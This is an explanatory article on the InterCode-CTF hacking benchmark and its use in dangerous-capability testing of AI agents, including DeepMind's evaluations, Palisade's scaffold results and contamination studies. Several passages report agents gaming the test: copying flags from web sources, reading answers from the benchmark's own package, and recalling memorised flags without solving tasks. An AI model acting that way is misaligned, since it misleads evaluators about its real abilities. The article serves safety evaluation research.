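# InterCode-CTF, the hacking benchmark co-authored by Akshara Prabhakar: its use in AI risk testing and its saturation

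## The benchmark and its first scores in 2023

InterCode-CTF is a benchmark for testing how well language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can hack. Testers give each model the same 100 beginner hacking puzzles and compare the scores. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago assembled the set in 2023 from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. In the first published test, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved 40 of the 100 puzzles.

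Google DeepMind used the benchmark in 2024 to help judge whether its Gemini models had dangerous hacking ability. In December 2024, Palisade Research reported a score of 95% with simple agents in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). The strongest models are now tested on much harder tasks. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models beat the most difficult cyber range, or simulated target network, that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Researchers still use the 2023 puzzles to test small models that run on local machines, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

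Two papers introduced the benchmark. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, June 2023) presented a general framework for testing models that write and run code, with the hacking puzzles as one extension. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, December 2023) described the benchmark in full and reported its first scores at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Akshara Prabhakar, the second author of both papers, was then a master's student at Princeton and has worked at Salesforce AI Research since June 2024.

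### How a task works

Capture the flag (CTF) is a security contest in which a player finds a hidden text string, the flag, by solving a puzzle or breaking into a deliberately weak system. In InterCode-CTF, the player is an agent, a language model that issues commands, reads their output and decides what to do next.

Each task consists of a written instruction, the files that the agent needs, and the correct flag, which the agent does not see. The software copies the files into a Docker container, a sealed-off Linux system that testers can reset after each attempt. This protects the host machine, since an agent with free use of a command line could delete files or do other lasting damage. The agent sends a command in Bash, the language of the Linux terminal, or in Python. The container runs it and returns the output or an error message, which the agent uses to choose its next command. A correct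 flag ends the task with a reward of 1. A wrong flag uses up a turn, but the agent may continue. If the agent does not submit the correct flag within 10 turns, the reward is 0, with no partial credit.

Yang and colleagues treat this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that sees only part of the system it acts on. At turn *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, the state of the system changes from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁, and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ₊₁. The state is the whole condition of the container, of which the agent observes only what its last command printed. The benchmark score is the share of tasks that end with a reward of 1.

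The workshop paper illustrates the loop with a forensics task. The agent receives a compressed copy of a disk, the name of a file somewhere on it, and a hint about a set of forensic tools. It unpacks the copy and checks that the tools are present, then prints the partition table to find where the Linux partition begins. It uses that position to list the partition's files and searches the list for the name to find the file's internal number. It then uses that number to print the file, reads the flag and submits it. No step is hard for someone who knows the tools, but each command depends on a number or name that an earlier one revealed, so an agent could not write the whole solution in advance.

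### How the authors made the tasks

Two of the authors, both with some CTF experience, built all 100 tasks in six hours. For each task, they solved the puzzle on the picoCTF website, copied its instruction and files into the benchmark, added any missing software to the container, and solved it again there to confirm that an agent could. Yang and colleagues report that tasks took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve, and difficult ones up to 15. A hundred tasks at 3.5 minutes each would take just under six hours, so the two figures may come from the same measurement.

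The June paper's main text describes a dataset of 100 puzzles, but its paragraph on limitations still gives the number as four, a sign of how recent the work was.

The tasks fall into six categories. General skills covers basic work with files, text and the terminal. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its code, and cryptography means breaking or undoing encryption. In forensics, the player recovers information from files and disks. Binary exploitation uses a flaw in a compiled program to attack it, and web exploitation does the same to a website.

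### GPT-4's 40 of 100

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 "out of the box", with a plain prompt that described the terminal, the loop and the goal and included three worked examples. The results differed sharply by category:

| Category | Tasks | Solved by GPT-4 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Cryptography | 19 | 4 | 21% |
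| Forensics | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Binary exploitation | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Web exploitation | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Half of the successes came from general skills. On the other 67 tasks GPT-4 solved 20, or 30%.

The tasks GPT-4 solved took 3.9 turns on average and none took five or more, although the limit was 10. The six-step disk task above is longer than any of these. Yang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not adapt when its first approach failed, and tended to repeat its commands with small changes. On their workshop poster, they listed two further weaknesses: trying to solve a task in a single step, and not knowing what to look for.

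The published logs mostly support this reading, with some complications. In one task, a short Python program asks for a password, which is in its source code, and prints the flag if the password is right. GPT-4 found the password on the second turn and sent a sensible command to feed it to the program. On an ordinary Linux terminal the command should have produced the flag, but here the terminal returned only the password. GPT-4 submitted the password as the flag, was rejected, and repeated the same steps for its remaining turns, which is plainly a failure to adapt. But the test software may have been partly at fault, because the logged output is what one would expect if the container had run only the first half of the command. In a reverse-engineering task, GPT-4 did change its approach. It stopped searching the program's text and wrote a script to unscramble a password, but the script failed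 with a syntax error.

Speed was the one respect in which GPT-4 clearly beat the authors: it got through 10 turns within 30 seconds.

The first outside use of the benchmark was to test how well a new model worked as an agent, and had little to do with hacking risk. In October 2023 Xu, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Lemur*, released Lemur-70B-Chat, an openly available model made by training Meta's Llama-2-70B further on program code and instructions. InterCode-CTF was one of their 13 agent tests, chosen because the player has to explore before it can act. Lemur-70B-Chat scored 22%, compared with 37% for GPT-4, 16% for CodeLlama-34B, 11% for GPT-3.5 and 9% for Llama-2-70B-Chat. Xu and colleagues also sorted the 100 tasks by category. Both GPT-4 and Lemur-70B-Chat did far better at general skills than at cryptography or reverse engineering.

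The gap between GPT-4's scores of 37 and 40 is too small to mean much. If a model had a 40% chance of solving each task, its total would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 4.9 tasks. The variation would be smaller if the model almost always solved some tasks and almost never solved others, but a difference of three could still easily arise by chance.

### Scaffold, elicitation and pass@k

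Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 but gave it no score because they could not get it to reply consistently with commands their software could read. Xu and colleagues obtained 11% with the same model. A benchmark result therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control loop built around the model to make it an agent. When testers try to bring out a model's best performance, this is called elicitation.

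The June paper gave evidence of how much these choices matter on tasks other than hacking. GPT-4 answered 9.1% of a set of database questions with a single try, and 73.7% when it could run queries, see the results and correct itself over 10 turns. Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a prompt in the ReAct style, in which a model writes out its reasoning between actions. Its score rose from 47.3% to 58.7% on the database questions but fell from 46.5% to 20.5% on Bash tasks. The comparison is imperfect, because the simpler method stopped as soon as an answer was correct, while under ReAct the model had to decide when to stop. Still, no scaffold was best for everything. Yang and colleagues reported only one scaffold for the hacking puzzles, and named further models and reasoning methods as future work. GPT-4's score of 40 is therefore better read as a lower bound on its ability.

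Repeated attempts are another way to raise a score. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of *k* independent attempts. If a model solves a given task with probability *p* in one attempt, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so its chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A task solved 30% of the time in one attempt is solved 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time within five.

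In practice testers do not know *p* and have to estimate it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn against putting a measured success rate straight into this formula. The result is biased: an unluckily low measurement pulls the answer down by more than an equally lucky high one pushes it up. They instead run *n* attempts on each task, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* successes, and average the following over all tasks:

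$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n* recorded, are all failures. With three successes in 10 attempts and *k* = 5, it is 21/252, which gives an estimate of 92%. The cruder method would have given 83%. Repeated attempts can raise the score a lot. The model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

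A benchmark total alone isn't enough to work out pass@k. With five attempts per task, a model that first scored 40 out of 100 would still score 40% if it always solves the same 40 tasks and never the others, but 92% if it has a 40% chance on every task.

Whether repeated attempts should count depends on what the test is for. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that an attacker usually knows at once when a break-in has worked, and so can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. This is true of cracking a file on one's own computer, but much less so of guessing passwords on a login page that locks the account after a few wrong ones.

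### Limits visible at the start

GPT-4's score of 40 came from one run per task, and Wei and colleagues list the 2023 test among those without repeated sampling. The June paper shows GPT-4 working through a binary exploitation task and submitting a flag, but in the December results it solved none of the four tasks in that category. A different run, a different prompt or a relabelled task could each explain the difference.

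Only six of the 100 tasks involve web or binary exploitation, the two categories that deal most directly with attacking software, so an agent could score 94% without solving any of them. GPT-4 solved every web task, but there were only two. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortage of web tasks to the container's lack of a browser, which ruled out puzzles where the player has to look at a page.

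Some tasks, including one of GPT-4's published successes, also depended on live picoCTF servers that the benchmark's creators did not control. Several of these servers had gone offline by 2025. Wei and colleagues excluded 10 tasks as faulty: seven because their servers were offline, two because the flag was in an image that a text-only agent could not read, and one because a file was missing. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, the version in a UK government collection of tests, drops all 22 tasks that need internet access. Percentages from different groups therefore do not always refer to the same set of tasks.

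Finally, the puzzles were public long before any model was tested on them, and picoCTF players publish their solutions online. A model's training data may therefore include a task or its answer, a problem known as contamination. Chen and colleagues had already written their 164 problems by hand because the public code used to train their model contained solutions to many existing ones. InterCode-CTF instead reused public puzzles for speed and realism. The tasks were then released openly, and the paper prints several of the flags. The prompt for every task also gave GPT-4 a worked example that is itself a task from the benchmark, and the paper shows GPT-4 solving that task with the same four commands.

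## Google DeepMind's use of the benchmark in 2024

Yang and colleagues presented the puzzles mainly as a hard test of interactive coding. In 2024, Google DeepMind used them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm.

### The purpose of dangerous-capability evaluations

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning behind such tests. Developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn in training, so they could unintentionally produce one that is good at cyberattacks. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation measures whether it is inclined to use its abilities for harm. The paper suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone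 misuses it or that it misbehaves on its own. A worrying result could lead the developer to pause training, delay a release or tighten security.

Google DeepMind defined cyber-offense broadly, to include finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection by people and software. InterCode-CTF covers little of this. In most tasks the agent already has the files it needs, and nobody is trying to detect it.

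CTF puzzles appealed to testers largely for practical reasons. Heckel (2024) points out in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge master's thesis, that they are self-contained and easy to run in large numbers. A flag is also either right or wrong, so testers do not need an expert to grade the answers. Even beginner puzzles were hard enough for the models of the time, as GPT-4 had solved only 40 of 100.

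### Gemini 1.0 and the three tiers

Google summarised its first results in *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini 1.0 technical report, which it published in December 2023 and later expanded. The testers gave the models a Bash command line and a range of CTF challenges. Ultra, the largest model, could solve various "entry-level, tactical challenges", but every model struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. The models were also poor at finding vulnerabilities in source code and at recognising which software changes fixed a security flaw. Google described the tests as an early warning system that would show where safety work was needed.

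DeepMind gave the details in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, March 2024). According to Palisade's *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks, or 30%. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of tests, attribute this score to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Heckel describes the score as marginally better than that of Lemur-70B-Chat, which had solved 22 of 100 tasks.

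DeepMind's percentages are hard to compare with GPT-4's because DeepMind left out some of the 100 tasks, and GPT-4 may have solved many or few of those. If DeepMind dropped 19, GPT-4 could have solved between 21 and 40 of the remaining 81 (26% to 49%).

InterCode-CTF was the easiest of three sets of challenges. DeepMind explains the arrangement in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report on later models. Its own in-house puzzles formed the middle tier. For the hard tier it used challenges from Hack The Box, a platform where people practise breaking into deliberately vulnerable machines. Google published results for all three tiers in June 2024 in *Gemma 2*, a report on a family of models that anyone can download:

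| Model | InterCode-CTF (easy) | In-house (medium) | Hack The Box (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28/76 (37%) | 3/13 | 0/13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62/76 (82%) | 4/13 | 0/13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34/76 (45%) | 1/13 | 0/13 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 12/76 (16%) | 0/13 | 0/13 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved more than twice as many easy tasks as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but it solved only one more medium task and no hard ones. The easy tasks already left little room for improvement, and the hard tasks did not yet distinguish between any of the models. DeepMind had reported 82% on the benchmark six months before Palisade reported 95%, but Palisade compared its result with the earlier 24 of 81.

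A model can also make progress on tasks without completing any of them. The *Gemma 2* report gives an example from a different test, which measured whether an agent could copy itself to other machines and obtain the resources to keep running. Neither Gemini model completed any of the 10 tasks, but Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 25 of 45 intermediate steps, compared with 16 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepMind also estimated how much information an expert would have to supply to get each model through all the tasks, which fell from 13,026 bits for 1.0 Ultra to 11,046 for 1.5 Pro. The Hack The Box results include no such measure of partial progress, so a model that scored 0 out of 13 could have nearly succeeded or never got started.

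DeepMind's label for the easy tier is also questionable. *Gemini 2.5* places easy challenges "at the level of a college student", but the InterCode-CTF puzzles come from a high-school platform. The label also covers a newer set of tests in the same report, which may explain the mismatch. OpenAI, by contrast, sorts its own CTF challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The distinction matters because solving high-school puzzles is weaker evidence of skill than solving college ones, and failing them is stronger evidence of weakness.

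### Which tasks DeepMind left out

The Inspect Evals version of the benchmark is named `gdm_intercode_ctf`, after Google DeepMind. When its maintainers compared their task list with DeepMind's, they found that the main text of the March 2024 paper gives 19 excluded tasks but the appendix lists 26. Palisade's description of DeepMind's exclusions implies yet another total, and so do the results of June 2024:

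| Account | Tasks excluded | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's main text, according to Inspect Evals | 19 | 81 |
| DeepMind's appendix, according to Inspect Evals | 26 | 74 |
| DeepMind's exclusions, according to Palisade | 22 | 78 |
| DeepMind's results of June 2024 | 24 | 76 |
| Inspect Evals' own version | 22 | 78 |

The same 19 tasks, all of which need internet access, appear in Palisade's account, in the appendix as Inspect Evals describes it, and among Inspect Evals' own exclusions. Removing them leaves 81 tasks, the total in DeepMind's reported score. The simplest explanation is that the score of 24 out of 81 excludes only these 19, and that the other seven tasks in the appendix belong to a different run or a later decision. At least one of the seven was an obvious candidate for removal, since Palisade found that it duplicates another task. But Palisade names three different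 extra exclusions, two with flags inside images and one that depends on a website that has since changed, and the discrepancy remains unresolved.

Counting 74 tasks instead of 81 makes little difference to the assessment of Gemini 1.0, because 24 successes would be 32% instead of 30%. The difference matters more to anyone who wants to repeat the test. Inspect Evals also excludes three tasks that DeepMind kept, on the grounds that they need internet access. If they do, and DeepMind's agents had no connection, Gemini could not have solved them.

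The two versions also differ in their scaffolds. DeepMind's agents worked in a Bash shell, while Inspect Evals provides both Bash and Python tools and prompts the model to reason step by step. By default, it ends a task after three wrong flags or 50 messages. The Inspect Evals maintainers could not check the original score because Google had withdrawn the Gemini 1.0 models. Newer models scored around 90% on the Inspect Evals version in 2026, but these scores are therefore not directly comparable with Gemini's 30%.

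### The Frontier Safety Framework

Two months after the paper on dangerous capabilities, Google published rules for acting on such results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model may pose severe risk without added safeguards. To set one, Google works out the main ways in which a model could cause harm, then identifies the minimum abilities it would need. The first version had two CCLs for cybersecurity:

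- **Cyber autonomy level 1:** the model can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. People with little expertise can already carry out such attacks, but automation would make them cheaper and allow many more of them.
- **Cyber enablement level 1:** the model can enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. These currently take considerable expertise.

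In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) connect the framework to the March paper, whose tests they describe as a possible basis for a future early warning system. They also write that models at the time could not pose the risks the framework addresses.

Google planned to set each warning threshold well below the CCL. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. The threshold is meant to be low enough that a model that has not reached it will still be below the CCL at the next test. If a model does reach it, Google draws up a response, which may include stronger protection against theft of the model and closer control over its use. If those safeguards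 are not ready, Google may pause further development or release.

The framework specified no benchmark or passing score, so outsiders could not tell what InterCode-CTF result, if any, would have triggered a warning. Google has since revised the *Frontier Safety Framework*, and version 3.1 includes Tracked Capability Levels as well as the CCLs.

### What a low score can rule out

DeepMind states its reasoning most clearly in *Gemini 2.5*. It argues that a model that performs poorly on the three tiers cannot fully automate attacks, but could still help human attackers substantially by speeding up parts of an attack that the puzzles do not cover. DeepMind later tested one such part, avoiding detection, with separate challenges from an outside vendor, described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025).

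The second half of this argument is sound, because a person who uses a model to write convincing emails or adapt existing code does not need it to solve a puzzle on its own. The first half assumes that a model able to automate real attacks would need the skills the puzzles require, and that a model with those skills would show them on the test.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, shows how much depends on them. Let *A* mean that a model can fully automate attacks, and *L* that it gets a low score. Then

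$$\frac{P(A\mid L)}{P(\text{not }A\mid L)}=\frac{P(L\mid A)}{P(L\mid\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

A low score nearly rules out the ability only if a model that has it would almost never score low. In a hypothetical example, a tester starts with a 10% probability that the model has the ability, and a model without it would score low 90% of the time. If a model with the ability would score low only 1% of the time, a low score reduces the tester's probability to about 0.1%. If poor testing or irrelevant puzzles raise that 1% to 30%, the probability falls only to about 3.6%.

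Some attacks need very little of what InterCode-CTF tests. Heckel describes Mirai, malware that scanned the internet for cheap devices with weak default passwords and infected 65,000 of them in its first 20 hours. An agent could imitate that attack without being able to solve a cryptography puzzle. Heckel also found that language models could carry out simple attacks on known vulnerabilities with ready-made hacking tools. But an agent that cannot search a disk or correct its own script is unlikely to manage a long attack on an unfamiliar network. Failures on the general-skills tasks are therefore more informative than failures in cryptography, but the total of 24 out of 81 does not distinguish between them.

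Google's descriptions make the link to real attacks look closer than it is. Google's *Model Page* (2024) for the Gemma models says that the company's CTF tests measure the ability to exploit vulnerabilities and gain unauthorised access. That description fits Hack The Box, but few InterCode-CTF tasks involve attacking software. The assumption that a dangerous model would do well on CTFs is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats strong performance on a different set of challenges as necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world danger.

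The argument also works only if the score is low. Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved 82% of the easy tier by June 2024, so for DeepMind's stronger models the case against full automation had to rest on the other two tiers.

The test may not have brought out the model's full ability. According to Palisade, Phuong and colleagues found that agents often knew the correct action but did not rank it first, which suggests that more attempts could have raised the score. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's result also rose from 24 of 81 in March to 28 of 76 in June. Google did not explain the change, which could be due to chance or a different set-up. In its framework, Google counted abilities that a model could gain from foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding, but listed better elicitation as work still to do. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI later described its own CTF results as probable lower bounds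 for the same reason.

Weak elicitation matters most for models that anyone can download, such as Gemma 2. Their developer cannot take them back after release, and other people can keep improving the scaffold or train the model further. Heckel puts the cost of fine-tuning a large open model at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The relevant score for these models is what a determined outsider could eventually reach, which may be well above the developer's own. Palisade argued in December 2024 that models had scored well below their ability in earlier tests, including DeepMind's.

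## Palisade's 95% with simple agents in December 2024

Palisade based this argument on an agent it improved over several weeks. The final version solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks within five attempts, using ordinary command-line tools and published prompting methods. The result reflects both a better scaffold and newer models, and some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

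### From the baseline to the final agent

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* starts from a baseline close to the 2023 agent, with the same limit of 10 turns. The model saw the task description and its last five commands with their output. The software cut each output to 500 characters, so an agent that printed a long file saw only a fragment of it. Palisade ran this baseline on the 85 tasks it considered solvable:

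| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 (47%) | 53 (62%) |
| GPT-4o | 26 (31%) | 43 (51%) |
| o1-preview | 49 (58%) | not tested |

Agents sometimes solved a task in one attempt and failed it in another with identical settings, so Palisade counted repeated attempts (pass@k). Because of the cost, it did not give o1-preview ten attempts. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4, but its later scores suggest that the baseline suited it badly.

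Palisade then read its logs and removed the obstacles it found. It gave the agent its full history of commands and outputs, and raised the limit on each output to 3,500 characters. Agents had often found a flag with no turn left to submit it, so Palisade allowed 12 turns instead of 10. It used OpenAI's structured output feature, which makes a model reply in a fixed format, so that the software could reliably read the model's commands and flags. It also installed common security tools and programming packages, including ones the model had tried to use. The agent still could not use text editors or other interactive programs.

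After these changes, Palisade compared several ways to organise the agent's work. In Plan&Solve, the agent looks at the list of files, writes a plan and carries it out, then plans again before turn 6. A first version of ReAct, in which GPT-4o reasons before each command and has at most 10 turns, solved 83% of the tasks. ReAct&Plan solved 95%. It raises the limit to 30 turns and adds a single planning step before turn 12, with o1-preview writing the plan and GPT-4o writing the thoughts and commands.

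Palisade also tried Tree of Thoughts, hoping to solve the remaining tasks. In this method, the agent proposes five possible next commands. For each one, the software resets the container, replays the earlier commands and runs the new one. An evaluator then keeps the two most promising results, and the agent continues from those. Tree of Thoughts did no better than ReAct&Plan, and Palisade found that fresh attempts with ReAct worked better than branching within one attempt.

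By category, the final agent's results were as follows:

| Category | Tasks in the full set | Tasks Palisade used | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | 33 | 29 | 29 (100%) |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 26 | 25 (96%) |
| Cryptography | 19 | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Forensics | 15 | 12 | 10 (83%) |
| Binary exploitation | 4 | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| Web exploitation | 2 | 2 | 2 (100%) |
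| All | 100 | 85 | 81 (95%) |

Palisade reports 91% for forensics, but solving 10 of 12 tasks is 83%. It also lists binary exploitation among the categories it saturated, based on one task. Only three of the 85 tasks involve binary or web exploitation, so the 95% mainly measures skill at finding, decoding and unscrambling information.

### How much came from the scaffold

The jump from Gemini 1.0's 24 of 81 tasks to Palisade's 95% reflects a change of model as well as elicitation, so GPT-4o's own scores are better evidence of what elicitation added. With the baseline, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 within ten. When it did both the planning and the acting in ReAct&Plan, it solved 79 within five, so the redesigned scaffold added 36 tasks with half as many attempts.

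Palisade also changed one feature of the final agent at a time, a procedure known as an ablation study:

| Change to the final agent | Solved (of 85) | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 | 10 |
| Original command format instead of structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
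| No additional software packages | 78 | 3 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| Plan from GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Only the top two changes clearly matter. Two runs of the same agent could easily differ by two or three tasks, so the smaller effects can't be ranked from the table. Allowing five attempts per task may also understate the harm from some changes, since a less reliable agent can still succeed once. Palisade calls ReAct its most significant improvement, but the support for this comes from the comparison between designs, since every variant in the table keeps ReAct and the full command history.

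Part of the gain came from structured output, a feature that OpenAI supplied with the model. Earlier testers could not have added it to an older model just by writing a better prompt, so it is harder to separate elicitation from model progress.

Palisade improved its agent by studying failures on the same tasks it used for the final score, which is another reason for caution. Longer memory and more turns should help on almost any puzzle, but some choices, such as which packages to install, may fit these 85 tasks particularly well. Tasks held back until the end would have shown how much of the improvement carries over to new ones.

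*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) independently reported a similarly large effect. Its scaffold, CTFAgent, looks up relevant security knowledge at two stages of a task and gives the model interactive command lines and specialised tools. CTFAgent solved 73 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks, up from 39 without these additions. Switching to OpenAI's o1 model added 11 more. The scaffold therefore contributed about three times as much as the newer model, although the newer model had less room to improve the score.

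### Comparing scores on different task sets

Palisade excluded 15 tasks, 12 of them because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Counting all 15 as failures lowers its score to 81 of 100, still about twice GPT-4's original 40. Gemini 1.0 would have scored at most 43 of 100, even if it had solved all 19 tasks missing from DeepMind's total of 81.

EnIGMA came closer to Palisade's result. Abramovich and colleagues published this agent, which has special tools for working with interactive programs, in September 2024, and Palisade gives its score as 72 of 100. Palisade excluded 15 of those tasks. On the remaining 85, EnIGMA would have scored between 67% (57 tasks), if it had solved all 15 excluded tasks, and 85% (72 tasks), if it had solved none of them. Palisade's agent therefore solved at least nine more tasks than EnIGMA, whether counted on the 85 tasks or on all 100.

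The result shows that an agent could do well on these puzzles without interactive tools, which was Palisade's point. It does not establish the broader claim that the simpler design was better. Palisade's account does not give the number of attempts behind EnIGMA's score, so Palisade's five attempts per task may explain part of the lead.

### Remembered answers

Palisade suspected contamination because its results were far above earlier ones from fairly similar agents, and because an agent based on GPT-3.5 sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks when it was stuck. To test this, Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and gave it 12 turns for each. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Two of the nine are copies of the same puzzle.

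Without these nine tasks, the final agent would still have solved at least 72 of the remaining 76, again 95%. But the test detects only flags that a model can produce on demand. A model may have learned from an online solution which file to open or which weakness a cipher has, and still need to run the commands to get the flag. It may also recall the solution only after seeing something familiar in the files.

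One of Palisade's logs appears to show memory of this kind. While working on one task, the agent visited a web address that belonged to another task and found that task's flag there. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* concludes that the training data probably included part of the benchmark. The agent also often finished within one or two turns. The possible overlap with training data weakens Palisade's interpretation of that speed, which could reflect skill, easy puzzles or familiarity.

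Contamination alone cannot explain GPT-4o's rise from 26 tasks to 79, because its training data did not change. But a better scaffold could have helped the model both to reason and to use what it had memorized.

Later experiments make memorised flags a less likely explanation for high scores, at least among newer models. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrote the program code in 14 InterCode-CTF tasks and two from Cybench, a harder benchmark, without changing what the programs did. Across nine models, some tested at two reasoning settings, agents solved 98.0% of the original tasks and 97.3% when names in the code were replaced with random ones, so they evidently did not depend on familiar names. When the code was heavily scrambled, success fell to between 23% and 29%, and most of the remaining successes came from three InterCode-CTF tasks that require little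 more than running a supplied script. If agents always solved those three, they solved only about 5% to 12% of the others. A model that had memorised the flags could have submitted them even when the code was scrambled.

These were all Python tasks that strong models could already solve, so the experiment says little about remembered solutions in, for example, disk forensics.

On other benchmarks, reused puzzles do seem to inflate scores. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found that agents solved 14.4% of the puzzles in NYU CTF Bench, a collection from past competitions, but only 6.3% in five live contests. The live puzzles may have been harder. In a separate test, they told one agent not to use prior knowledge of the task, and its average success fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. That instruction could also have discouraged the models from legitimately using what they knew about security.

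Web access also lets agents copy published answers. When Lee and colleagues added web search to the same agent, its score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 63 cases of the agent copying a flag from an outside source. In one, it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the answer from it. Palisade's agents apparently had internet access too, since Palisade kept seven tasks that need it, but Palisade reports no case of an agent looking up a solution.

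### How agents obtained the flags

A benchmark that checks only the submitted flag cannot distinguish an attack from a lucky find. For *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six recent models on 240 puzzles, including puzzles from InterCode-CTF. They located the first step that exploited the target and where the flag first appeared. They counted a solution as genuine if the flag came from the target after such a step. Language models did most of the labelling, and security researchers who checked a sample agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts.

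On InterCode-CTF, the median model recovered the flag in 79% of runs, and 64% of those recoveries were genuine, so about half of all runs contained a demonstrated attack. Counting only runs with a demonstrated attack lowered scores more on InterCode-CTF than on any of the study's other three benchmarks.

Across the four benchmarks, 151 of the doubtful cases came from flags that were exposed without an attack, and only 17 from recall or outside lookup. Many of the exposed flags need not count against the agent, since finding text in a file is the intended solution to some beginner puzzles. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that an exploit can look like a shortcut when a task is trivial. They also count a solution as genuine if the agent carries out a method it has memorised, so their figure of 17 is not an estimate of all contamination.

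In one InterCode-CTF log, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly recalled the flag. The task required a program from a server that the agent could not reach. After several failed downloads, the agent called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag without ever running the program. A tester who checked only flags would have recorded a success on a task that could not be solved as intended.

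### New puzzles in live contests

Live contests avoid the problem of memorised flags because their puzzles are new. According to Ji and colleagues, CTFAgent ranked in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams in picoCTF 2024, the annual contest on the platform that supplied the InterCode-CTF tasks.

Claude did considerably better a year later, when Anthropic entered it in picoCTF 2025. It solved 32 of 41 challenges and finished 297th of 10,460 teams, which put it in the top 3% of all teams and the top 5% of the 6,533 that solved at least one challenge. The challenges ranged from beginner to expert level, so Claude's score of 78% is not directly comparable with Palisade's 95%.

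The contest gave further evidence that the set-up matters. Keane Lucas, an Anthropic researcher, told Axios that he began by pasting the first challenge into the ordinary Claude website (*Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, 2025). Claude was slowest while a researcher passed information back and forth by hand, and much faster once it had direct access to a Linux system designed for security work. Because the puzzles were new, memorised answers can't explain the improvement, though the challenges at each stage may have differed in difficulty.

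Claude was less successful in expert contests. In April 2025 it solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest competitions. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-5 placed 25th of 368 active teams at ASIS CTF, another leading contest, according to *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025).

By 2026, picoCTF itself had trouble separating the best teams. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, the contest's organisers (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) report that the top 50 teams solved every challenge. The median time to the first solution of a hard challenge had fallen from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five. The organisers could not see which tools the teams used, but consider AI the most likely cause. They argue against leaked answers as the cause because the fast solutions began as soon as the contest opened, on new challenges, whereas past leaks had produced delayed bursts of solutions among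 weaker teams.

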